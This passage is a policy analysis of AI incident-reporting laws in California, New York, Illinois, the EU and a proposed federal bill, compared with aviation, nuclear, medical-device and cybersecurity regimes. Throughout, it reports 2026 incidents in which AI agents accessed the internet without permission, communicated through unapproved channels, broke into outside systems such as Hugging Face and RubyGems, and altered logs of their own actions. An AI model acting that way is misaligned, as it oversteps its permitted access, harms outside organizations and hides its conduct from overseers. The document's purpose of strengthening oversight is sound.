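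Updates matter as much as the first report because early accounts can be incomplete, as OpenAI's was in July. The Code requires a company to send new information every four weeks. In California, a company "may" file an amended report but doesn't have to, so Cal OES could be left with the first version.

A short first report is reasonable while engineers are still trying to stop an agent. A report that short is harder to justify 15 days after discovery if no follow-up is required. New York may be able to ask for more, because the RAISE Act lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services make rules, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

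### Who sees it

Developers and members of the public file reports through a confidential online portal, described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Cal OES must review the developers' reports and may review the public's. Cal OES and the attorney general may, but need not, pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies after they "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.

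That list leaves out foreign governments and the incident's victims. If a California report had mentioned the Australian health portal, SB 53 would not have expressly allowed Cal OES to send the report to Services Australia. Officials could perhaps have warned the agency without sharing the report, or asked the federal government to warn it.

New York's office can share reports with "other governmental entities" at its discretion, and must consider sending them to the state's attorney general. Illinois requires developers to report to its attorney general from the start. If New York accepts a federal reporting standard in place of its own, developers must still send the state copies of their federal reports. California does not require such copies.

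Large developers also send the states summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries could describe a dangerous ability before it causes an incident. However, California and Illinois restrict them to staff who need to know, and the sharing provisions in those states do not mention the summaries. New York allows its office to share them. Arnold and Llerena find the restrictions confusing, since the federal government is usually better placed than a state agency to act on a national security risk.

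The EU's AI Office must handle reports under the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the AI Act. Article 78(5) allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with countries outside the EU that have confidentiality agreements with them. Arnold and Llerena see this as a way for the United States to learn about risks that its own laws do not require companies to report. It could work well for American companies' models, but only if there is an agreement and the AI Office chooses to share.

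#### What the public learns

California, New York and Illinois all exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Instead, Cal OES must give California's legislature and governor an "anonymized and aggregated" yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, starting on January 1, 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 1, 2029.

Anonymizing, which works well for thousands of hospital patients, works poorly for a handful of AI companies because a summary detailed enough to be useful may reveal which company was involved. Cal OES could respond by removing most of the detail. The first summary may also contain little, since officials decided that the best-known incident of 2026 fell below the threshold.

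There are good reasons for some secrecy. A report may describe an unfixed software flaw or a way around a model's safeguards. It can also contain trade secrets, and companies will write more openly if competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers cannot read it. These reasons are strongest in the first days and for particular technical details.

If everything were kept confidential, Cal OES staff would have to provide the scrutiny that outsiders provided in 2026. Outside researchers connected OpenAI's agents to the attacks on the wikis and RubyGems that year. Arnold and Llerena observe that academics, employees of rival companies and online skeptics asked many of the most useful questions about the Hugging Face breach, and could do so because the discussion was public.

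Publishing redacted reports after a delay would preserve most of the benefits of both. Illinois already requires large developers to publish a redacted copy of each safety audit within 30 days of receiving it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A state could require the same for incident reports once the developer had fixed any flaws. At a minimum, officials could confirm whether they have received a report. The European Commission has done this for some of OpenAI's incidents without releasing the contents, which allowed outsiders to ask why RubyGems was not among them.

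### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on June 25, 2026, three weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. In July, LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) listed the bill as pending before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, with Moran as the only sponsor and no amendments.

The bill would require much broader reporting than any of the state laws. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to decide which models and developers the bill covers, using capability or other thresholds. Covered developers would have to report a model's attempts to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access, even if no one was hurt. They would also have to report credible attempts to steal model weights, and dangerous new capabilities in cyberattacks, weapons development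 or automated AI research.

A developer would also have to report a near miss if serious harm was reasonably likely and only luck or someone else's actions prevented it. If the developer's own safeguards worked, this category would not apply. This would keep the number of reports down, but the government would learn less about safeguards that only just held.

The Hugging Face breach would probably have been reportable because the agents gained unauthorized access to other companies' systems. The bill excludes tests designed to elicit such behavior, but its exclusion is narrower than SB 53's. It applies only if the model is not in production use and the behavior does not indicate what the model would do in production, and GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale.

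The Secretary of Commerce would have to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about each report within 30 days, or within 48 hours if serious harm was imminent or continuing. The public would see less than in California, because the bill exempts the information from federal, state and local disclosure laws and does not require even an anonymized annual summary.

Its most contentious provision may be the limit on how governments can use reports. No one could use a report as evidence against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case, and no government could use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it. Officials could still use the information to respond to a danger or to enforce the reporting duty itself. They could also hold the developer liable for the incident if they proved the case with independently obtained evidence.

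This protection gives companies a strong reason to be candid, especially about their own mistakes. It could also prevent a regulator from ordering a developer to fix a weakness it had just reported, unless the regulator could show that the order responded to a risk to national security or public safety. That exception is broad enough to cover most serious cases, but companies could still challenge its use in court. A narrower rule could bar using a report to punish the developer but allow using it to set safety requirements.

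The bill does not preempt state reporting laws, so developers would have to file both federal and state reports unless the states accepted the federal standard. Another House bill, H.R. 9333, would instead have the National Institute of Standards and Technology set up a voluntary reporting program and support a national database of AI flaws, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*. This program could gather reports about many more systems, but a developer could keep an incident quiet by not taking part.

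## How regulators could find what companies do not report

A mandatory reporting law, like a voluntary program, relies on the developer to notice an event, decide that it qualifies and report it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objected that California's law has "no systematic way to verify compliance". The advocacy group expected enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

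Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee, made a similar point at the August 2026 hearing on the Hugging Face breach. "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," she said, according to Mission Local. Her remark means that a senior legislator could not tell whether companies were complying seven months after the law took effect, though it is not evidence that any company broke the law.

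Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 more favorably as a "trust but verify" law, an approach they trace to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the claims. The law specifies in detail what companies must disclose, but California has not yet built most of what it needs to check those disclosures. Singer and colleagues agree that the state needs a stronger system for assessing models.

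The 2026 incidents show several points at which reporting can break down.

| What goes wrong | Example from 2026 | Who might have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer does not look | Anthropic found a January break-in only after its July search | An auditor with access to test records |
| Staff see warning signs but do not connect them | Separate OpenAI teams saw parts of the problem in May, June and July | An employee or an auditor on site |
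| An event seems to fall below the threshold | Cal OES considered the Hugging Face breach not reportable | An agency able to examine the company's records |
| The developer knows but waits | OpenAI took about four weeks to tell Services Australia | An employee |

### What companies publish

Large developers publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a transparency report. According to Mondaq's *California enacts SB 53*, the report must include the results of the company's catastrophic risk assessments, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and what else the company did to follow its framework.

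Outsiders can compare these documents with each other and with what the company does, as the watchdog group The Midas Project did in its complaint against OpenAI. Outsiders can also find gaps in a company's plans by reading its framework, for example if it does not explain how the company contains models during hacking tests.

It is much harder to tell from the documents whether a company did what it promised. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) points out that under OpenAI's proposal for a federal law based on the three state laws, a developer would write its own framework, write the report on it and decide what to withhold as a trade secret or security risk. An annual audit would not solve this if the auditor checked only whether the company followed its framework, and not the redactions or whether the report was complete.

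SB 53 requires developers to explain their redactions as far as they safely can and to keep the original text for five years, but it doesn't require them to send that text to the state. Khan suggests having developers file a confidential, unredacted copy with a regulator and giving someone the authority to settle disputes about redactions. Filing the copy would take companies little work, since they already have the text.

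The law bans materially false statements, but a late amendment exempted those that were reasonable and made in good faith, according to the California Assembly committee's analysis. The exemption is fair to companies that make honest mistakes, but showing that a false statement was not an honest mistake usually takes internal messages that nobody outside the company has.

A transparency report is due only when a developer releases a model. The main model in the Hugging Face breach would never have had one, because OpenAI did not intend to release it.

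### Summaries of internal-use risk

SB 53 covers unreleased models mainly through confidential summaries. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public.

The word "any" means the duty covers only assessments the company has made. A developer's framework must describe how it handles risks from internal use, and a large developer must follow its framework, so it cannot skip assessments it has promised there. But the company decides how often to make them, which models to include and how thorough to be.

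By the end of June 2026, OpenAI staff had seen agents exchange messages through an unapproved channel and reach the internet without permission. A summary sent to Cal OES at that time would have mentioned this only if a risk assessment covered the model and included those observations. Without such an assessment, OpenAI would have had nothing to summarize, and Cal OES could not have told whether the company had found no risk or had not looked.

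California could fix part of this by requiring companies to list the frontier models they use internally, with the date of each model's latest assessment. A missing date would give officials a reason to ask questions. Officials would still need a minimum standard for the assessments, since companies could otherwise list superficial ones.

METR and other evaluators have argued that writing summaries on a regular schedule, rather than reports tied to a model's release, saves time and avoids pressure to rush assessments just before a launch, according to Arnold and Llerena.

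### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal what a company knew and when, which outsiders can rarely establish. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

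Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to post employees' rights at work, but concludes that it falls short overall.

SB 53 ties whistleblower protection to the same definitions as incident reports. To be protected, an OpenAI engineer who wanted to warn the attorney general in June would have needed reason to believe that the agents' messages pointed to a danger of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The engineer could instead have alleged a violation, but if the events were not reportable, OpenAI broke no reporting rule by keeping quiet. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees and more agencies, but it also mainly protects people who suspect a violation. Khan argues more broadly that whistleblower protection is only as enforceable as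 the definition of the conduct it covers. A lower threshold for incidents would therefore also protect more employees who come forward.

Another late amendment removed contractors from SB 53's protections, though contractors can be well placed to notice a problem. For example, an outside firm ran the tests in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems, and its staff would not have counted as Anthropic's employees.

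No whistleblower could have reported those break-ins before July, because apparently nobody at Anthropic had noticed them.

### Victims and outside researchers

Victims and researchers can discover incidents that a company has missed or kept quiet, as they did with RubyGems and the hijacked wikis. But they see only what happens outside the company, so no outsider would have known that agents had taken over a server inside OpenAI.

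Victims may not notice an intrusion either. When Anthropic contacted the first three organizations it had identified, two had not noticed the intrusions. RubyGems did announce the attack on its repository, but researchers did not publicly link it to OpenAI until four months later.

A public authority could shorten that delay if it had the power to question developers. After the RubyGems announcement, it could have sent the names of the malicious packages to each frontier developer and asked whether they appeared in its logs. OpenAI might have been able to answer within days. Cal OES accepts reports of critical safety incidents from the public, but SB 53 does not give it the power to demand answers from developers.

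### What the AI Office can demand

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request a developer's documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model itself if that information is insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk. The office can ask for access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A company that refuses access or sends misleading answers risks a fine.

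An evaluator with access to a model can run it to learn whether it is able to escape a test environment. But the office has to request logs and internal messages to find out whether the model escaped one in May, who noticed, and what they did next.

The articles on general-purpose models do not expressly allow officials to enter a developer's premises and search its files, so the office relies on the company to search its own files honestly. The threat of a fine helps deter deliberate concealment but does not prevent poor searches. Anthropic's first search, for example, missed a batch of transcripts, although the company had no apparent reason to hide them.

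A developer could also resist questions about a model it has never released, because lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such models. This disagreement will matter most if OpenAI or Anthropic refuses to answer the questions the office has already sent them.

### The invited inquiry at OpenAI

The investigators from METR and Redwood Research had access to OpenAI's internal records, which most regulators lack, because OpenAI invited them. The company also set the terms. Mission Local reports that the inquiry covered 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, even though OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The terms also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security failures and the company's response.

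The window opened about a month after the first known warning signs and closed six days before OpenAI found agents working inside its own research network. It included the June 27 alert and the takeover of the internal server, but the restrictions on subject matter excluded OpenAI's handling of those events.

Narrow terms can make sense for a short visit, and the investigators were open about the limits. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Mission Local that the investigators "did a good job" but their report did not really cover OpenAI's "organizational failures". A regulator would most need to understand those failures to decide whether the company had followed its framework or should have acted sooner.

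Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that outside auditors would be well placed to gather facts after an incident like this one. The inquiry supports their view, since outsiders with access could publish a detailed account within weeks. But the next company may not invite outsiders, especially if it expects embarrassing findings.

### Auditors with a legal mandate

California has started to create a profession of AI auditors, though no company has to use them yet. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law sets up independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess AI models for safety. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, describes the framework as voluntary and says the organizations must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess.

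A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry for AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight*, 2026). Registered auditors check whether a system complies with state law. Verification organizations, which the California Assembly committee's analysis calls "effectively super-auditors", can judge whether a model exceeds the legal minimum. AI safety groups supported SB 813, and technology trade associations opposed it.

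California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) told agencies to study ways to make this kind of oversight mandatory. One option was to place a verification organization inside every large developer to conduct periodic audits and evaluations. Another was to require independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies file.

An auditor based at OpenAI in June could have read the responders' notes on the June 27 alert and asked other teams whether they had seen anything similar. An auditor who visited once a year would probably have come too early or too late. An on-site auditor would also need the right to see records of internal tests without asking permission each time, and a duty to tell the state about serious findings, but the order does not specify either.

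The recommendations that followed in November go further by calling for the state to set baseline standards and for independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's summary. The order had raised the option of letting verification organizations decide which standards were adequate. It is better for the state to decide, because companies could otherwise choose whichever organization had the easiest standards.

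Governor-elect Xavier Becerra supports mandatory checks, saying that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety" (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). In December, California legislators proposed the Assure Act, which would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026).

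Even after a quick vote, it would take time to get auditors in place. Under the executive order, the Government Operations Agency has until May 1, 2027 to publish the criteria for becoming a verification organization, and until December 1, 2027 to complete the first steps on the auditor registry. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI, has urged Newsom to call a special legislative session or use his existing powers.

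The FRONTIER Act would license verification organizations nationally, but it could displace state reporting laws before those organizations were ready. Khan sees the same risk in OpenAI's federal proposal.

### Who the auditors would be

An auditor has a conflict of interest when the company it audits chooses and pays it, because it may lose the client if it reports too many problems. Khan mentions two standard remedies: rotating auditors and having someone other than the company select them. A state could also collect a fee from developers and pay the auditors itself, so that no developer could threaten to withhold payment.

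The governor's September announcement also mentioned the possibility of having independent third parties write companies' safety plans, but the order itself refers only to verifying them. Combining these roles would be a mistake, because an auditor that wrote a plan would be judging its own work.

Qualified auditors are also scarce. Khan thinks practically no firms can audit frontier AI. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, so they may soon be competing for the same few specialists.

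Khan suggests that the government could do the assessments itself. The United States relies on private assessors to check the security of cloud services used by federal agencies because there are too many for officials to handle. That reason is much weaker for frontier AI, which has only about five developers. Government assessors would not depend on a developer for income and could work with classified information about weapons and cyberattacks. Khan accepts that a mix of public and private assessors may be sensible if the number of models grows.

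There is a strong case for having government assessors investigate incidents, because incidents are few and may lead to penalties. Private auditors are more useful for routine checks that need someone on site throughout the year.

### Duties to detect incidents and keep the evidence

Auditors and investigators can only examine records that exist. SB 53 does not expressly require a developer to search for incidents or to keep the logs of its internal tests. A company could delete logs after a month and never discover what its agents had done.

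A duty to detect incidents would require developers to monitor agents and regularly search their records for signs of unauthorized access. OpenAI asked California for a monitoring requirement in August. Searching may take less work than companies fear. Anthropic found its first three incidents within about a day of starting its July search, although the batch it missed shows that a quick search can be incomplete.

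This duty would also close a loophole in the reporting deadline, which starts when a company discovers an incident. A law could count an incident as discovered once a reasonable search would have found it. Regulators would then have to define a reasonable search, perhaps by requiring companies to check every connection that agents make to outside systems during tests.

A rule on preserving evidence would have to cover the raw logs, because a company's written summary may leave out details that later matter. OpenAI found the Australian intrusion by reviewing old test runs, which it could not have done if it had deleted them. The agents in the July attack tampered with logs of their own actions, so developers should also keep copies that agents cannot alter. Storing everything forever would be expensive, but a fixed retention period, with an order to keep specific records longer once an investigation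 begins, would cover most cases.

### Power to demand records and testimony

Arnold and Llerena argue that authorities need investigative powers because they often cannot know which details matter until after a serious event. Reporting forms are less useful for finding those details because legislators have to write the questions in advance.

In California, the attorney general can already demand documents while investigating a possible violation. SB 53 gives Cal OES no comparable power, even though the office receives the reports and has to judge them. When it considered whether the Hugging Face breach met the threshold, it could not make OpenAI hand over the agents' logs or send engineers to answer questions, so officials had to rely on what the company chose to disclose.

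If Cal OES could compel companies to hand over records, it could check whether they had classified events correctly. Testimony would help officials learn what logs cannot show, such as why the staff on call in June advised that the test could continue. Officials could also ask about the subjects that OpenAI kept out of the METR and Redwood inquiry.

If regulators can compel companies to provide information, people who expect a legal investigation may write less down and speak more carefully. But Arnold and Llerena identify a problem with the current system, in which companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that do not cooperate. If officials could demand the same records from every company, a company would gain less by staying silent.

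The power needs limits to keep it from becoming a general license to search. A legislature could require Cal OES to identify a suspected incident and request only relevant records, and courts could settle disputes. The threshold for opening an inquiry should be lower than that for a reportable incident, since the purpose of an inquiry is often to find out whether an incident is reportable.

### Staffing and trade secrets

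New powers to question companies are of little use if regulators lack people who can understand the answers. Arnold and Llerena doubt that states have the resources and expertise to deal with national security risks from AI, and they expect governments to rely partly on outside assessors.

Funding alone may not solve this. Khan estimates that the draft Great American AI Act implied about $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates frontier models, but thinks the main difficulty would be hiring experts whom AI companies pay far more. Faster hiring procedures do not close that gap. Many candidates will also have worked at the companies they would be assessing, so agencies need rules on conflicts of interest and a waiting period before staff can return to industry.

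This field is small. One writer of *Trust but Verify* has since joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group now works at OpenAI. Such moves are not improper, and they spread knowledge between government and industry. If California barred everyone with industry ties, it would have few experts left to hire.

Understaffing at a regulator is most harmful when the law treats the regulator's missed deadline as approval. OpenAI's federal proposal would require CAISI to evaluate a model before release, but would let the developer go ahead if CAISI did not finish in time. Khan observes that this would make the requirement weakest when CAISI was busiest.

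Developers reasonably worry about trade secrets, because an investigator might see training methods that competitors would pay a great deal to learn. The risk is greater when an auditor works for several developers. On-site access reduces it by letting the auditor examine sensitive files without taking copies away. Regulators can also do much of their work without the most valuable secrets; to investigate an escape, they need logs, alerts and staff messages, but rarely the model's weights.

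### The incentive to test less

More scrutiny could lead companies to look less carefully for problems. A developer that runs few hacking tests will have few escapes to report, and one that writes a vague safety framework will easily pass an audit. Arnold and Llerena's warning about risk assessments also applies to SB 53's internal-use summaries.

Requiring a minimum amount of testing, as Arnold and Llerena recommend, removes much of the advantage of testing less. The requirement works best if someone other than the developer sets the minimum. An auditor who measures each company only against its own promises will tend to give the best marks to companies that promise little, so California has good reason to adopt state standards before it makes audits compulsory.

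Penalties also affect how carefully companies search. If a company faced the same fine for finding an old incident as for hiding one, its lawyers might advise against searching old logs. Regulators could be more lenient about incidents that a company finds and reports itself, while penalizing failures to search or keep records. Anthropic's decision to search its past tests would then count in its favor, even though the search turned up break-ins that nobody else had noticed.

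## How other safety-critical industries handle incident reports

Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants, medical devices, computer networks and self-driving cars have already faced many of the problems in the AI laws. Companies in these industries have kept quiet about failures, filed incomplete reports and argued that an event fell below the reporting threshold. American aviation and nuclear rules deal with these problems best, largely because operators must report many events that hurt nobody and have little time to debate whether an event qualifies.

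The table sets the five US regimes beside the AI rules. Aviation has two rows because it keeps accident notices apart from confidential reports.

| Regime | Reportable events | First deadline | Recipient | Protection for the reporter | Investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, mandatory | Death, serious injury, substantial damage, or a listed event such as an in-flight fire | Immediately | National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | None in the reporting rule | NTSB, which does not regulate airlines |
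| Aviation, voluntary | Any safety concern, including near misses | 10 days, to qualify for a waiver of penalties | NASA | Confidentiality and a limited waiver | None; NASA analyzes reports and sends alerts |
| Nuclear power | Emergencies, forced shutdowns, and faults that could have disabled a safety function | 1, 4 or 8 hours | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | None in the reporting rules | NRC |
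| Medical devices | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurred | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | A report is not an admission of fault | Manufacturer and FDA |
| Cybersecurity (CIRCIA, once in effect) | Substantial incidents at critical infrastructure | 72 hours | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Limits on use in lawsuits and enforcement | CISA, with subpoenas |
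| Automated driving | Crashes with the system in use | 5 days for serious crashes | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | None | NHTSA |
| State AI laws | Mostly events that cause death or injury | 72 hours or 15 days | State agencies | Confidentiality | In California, the attorney general |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Four kinds of harm, plus serious cybersecurity breaches under the Code | 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office | A report is not an admission of fault | AI Office |

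### Aviation

The eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* requires aircraft operators to notify the nearest NTSB office immediately after an accident. It requires the same notice for certain serious incidents, even if they harm no one. These include an in-flight fire, a pilot too ill to fly, an airliner landing on the wrong runway, and a collision warning that the crew had to obey to avoid a substantial risk of hitting another aircraft.

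A crew can recognize any of these events without estimating how much it raised the risk of a disaster. The aviation rule is just as specific about injuries, and it does not count a simple finger fracture as serious. In California, the same injury could make loss of control of an AI model reportable, because SB 53 requires only "bodily injury".

The first notice is short, but a full written report is due within 10 days of an accident. After a serious incident, the operator writes one only if the NTSB asks. The operator must also preserve flight recordings, maintenance records and internal memos about the event until the NTSB releases them. SB 53 has no such requirement. In recommendations to California published alongside its *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, LawAI proposes that developers preserve evidence of an incident for five years.

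Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) responsible for establishing the cause or probable cause of every civil aviation accident in the United States, as its chairwoman explains in Homendy (2026), *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. The board can recommend changes but cannot impose them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation. Wei and Heim think this separation helps investigations, because companies cooperate more readily with a body that cannot regulate them. Companies that take part also get access to information about the incident.

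#### NASA's confidential reports

The voluntary system exists because news of one airline's near miss never reached other airlines. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington after the crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

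The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. The FAA pays for it, and NASA, which has no authority over airlines, runs it. Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and anyone else can report hazards or mistakes, including their own. NASA's analysts remove identifying details and return the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, without keeping a copy. In *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA promises not to ask for the reports or use them in enforcement, except for reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA forwards with the names attached.

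People often describe this as immunity, but it is fairly narrow. A pilot who breaks a rule and reports it avoids a fine or a suspended license only if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

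Even then, the FAA can record a violation if it learns of the event from another source. The waiver removes the penalty only.

NASA now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has collected over 2.3 million in all. The trade publication AIN (2025) gives an average of 11,000 a month for 2025. Few reports lead to an urgent warning. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 and issued 36 alerts. The rest are still useful because researchers can search the database for patterns that no single pilot would notice.

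The number of reports is a poor measure of safety. When reports to a separate program for charter operators fell during 2025, the foundation behind it cautioned that employees might be taking part less. If AI developers' reports fell, officials would have the same trouble telling whether there had been fewer incidents or less reporting.

#### The warnings before the Potomac collision

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The NTSB then counted 15,214 close encounters between helicopters and commercial airplanes there from October 2021 to December 2024, a period with 944,179 commercial operations, Michigan Public (2025) reported. In 85 of the encounters, or about one every two weeks, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

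Homendy said the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the "FAA could have used any time", according to FlightGlobal. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) concluded that the FAA had not analyzed the data well enough or acted in time, and had overlooked warnings from local controllers. This is a serious objection to relying on near-miss reports alone. More reports to Cal OES would achieve little unless someone had the job of looking for patterns in them and the authority to act on those patterns.

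The NTSB itself had trouble getting records from another government agency. Washington Examiner's *NTSB* reports that the FAA's air traffic division declined to give investigators detailed safety data, and that Homendy objected to being told that subjects were "out of scope". OpenAI placed similar limits on the METR and Redwood Research investigators, who had no legal mandate with which to challenge the limits.

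### Nuclear power

A nuclear plant must report many faults in its safety equipment even if nothing has gone wrong as a result. eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* gives the operator one hour to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission after declaring an emergency and four hours after starting a shutdown that the plant's operating limits require. The operator has eight hours to report any condition that "could have prevented" equipment from shutting down the reactor, removing heat, controlling a radioactive release or limiting an accident.

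The last category has a sensible limit. A plant does not have to report a failed pump under that category if a backup in the same system was working and could have done the job. A similar AI rule would require a report when an agent got past one of the developer's controls and no other control stopped it. The rule would have covered OpenAI's agents, which reached the internet without permission in late May 2026. If a second barrier had kept them offline, OpenAI could have recorded the event internally instead of reporting it.

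The nuclear rules also have a better testing exception than SB 53. A plant does not have to report certain activations of its safety systems if they result from, and are part of, "a pre-planned sequence during testing". It must still report an unplanned activation during the same test. SB 53's exception depends on whether an evaluation was "designed to elicit" deception, which leaves room for dispute about the test's purpose. Under the nuclear wording, officials would ask whether the event was a planned step. OpenAI had planned for its agents to attack the ExploitGym exercises, but not Hugging Face.

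A nuclear plant that plans to issue a news release about a safety event, or to notify another government agency, must also tell the NRC within four hours. If California had this rule, OpenAI would have had to notify Cal OES the same day it emailed Services Australia in September. The rule would prevent developers from reporting an event to one government while treating it as too minor to report to another.

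The NRC wants these notices quickly because it may have to act at once to protect the public and because it needs accurate information when people are worried. During an event, the operator must keep it informed of any worsening and of "plant behavior that is not understood". It would also be useful to ask AI developers what they do not yet understand. In July, OpenAI's first account gave a motive for the attack that investigators later revised. The company might have been more cautious if it had been asked this.

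#### The 60-day report

A detailed written report follows within 60 days of discovery. Under eCFR's *Licensee event report system*, it must be clear enough for a reader who knows nuclear plants in general, but not that particular plant, to follow the whole event. It covers:

- when each thing happened and why each component failed;
- how the operator discovered each failure;
- the causes of any human error;
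- any similar events at the same plant that the operator knows about;
- what the operator will do to prevent a recurrence.

The NRC can require more information if an event is unusually complex or significant. Arnold and Llerena wanted answers to several of the same questions about the Hugging Face breach, but SB 53 does not require a report to answer any of them.

Strict rules do not guarantee that companies report honestly. In autumn 2001, the operator of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio persuaded the NRC to let it postpone an inspection. In 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a deep cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. In 2006, the operator admitted that employees had knowingly given the NRC false information, and agreed to pay $28 million. The NRC had inspectors based at the plant throughout, so an on-site auditor at an AI company would not guarantee honest reporting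 either.

The commission is also looking for rules to drop. NRC staff have proposed ending some of the non-emergency notifications, and *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) describes a much broader revision of reactor licensing and oversight that the commission proposed in September. A regulator with decades of reports can judge which kinds have been useful. California has no such record for AI, which is a reason to start with somewhat broader reporting requirements and review them after a few years.

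### Medical devices

A medical device manufacturer has 30 days to tell the FDA after learning that one of its products may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that hurt nobody but would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again. The deadline shortens to five working days if the company has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

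The FDA's test for malfunctions is a practical way to cover near misses. Like SB 53's deception category, it requires a prediction, but only about what would happen if one known fault recurred. An engineer can usually say whether a pump that delivers ten times the right dose would hurt a patient, but it is much harder to say whether falsified logs show that catastrophic risk has "materially increased". The words "may have caused" also let a company report before it is sure, and under the FDA's rules a report is not an admission that the device was at fault.

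Medical device problems have been under-reported for decades. In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. Congress responded in 1990 by requiring hospitals to report as well. Manufacturers still miss deadlines. A 2025 study in *The BMJ* by Everhart and colleagues examined more than four million manufacturer reports from 2019 to 2022. About 71% arrived within 30 days of the manufacturer learning of the event, and about 9% took more than six months.

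Auditors could measure the gap in 1986 because hospitals had their own records of what went wrong. Nobody can make the same comparison for frontier AI, because most records of an internal test belong to the developer.

Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database come from manufacturers that must file them by law. Purely voluntary reporting of AI incidents would probably give regulators very little information.

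### Cybersecurity

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in March 2022. It gives organizations in sectors such as energy, health care and finance 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident, counted from when they reasonably believe it occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. But the duty begins only when CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, issues a final rule saying which organizations and incidents it covers. CISA published a draft in April 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline and postponed the final rule to May 2026. In June 2026, Khan noted that "reportable incident" still had no settled definition, and expected the same difficulty with the term "critical safety incident".

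The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act carries a similar risk, because the Commerce Department would first have to decide which models and developers to cover. LawAI's recommendations to California are safer in this respect because the statute itself would list the reportable events, and Cal OES could add to the list by regulation. A slow agency would then delay additions to the list, but not the whole reporting duty.

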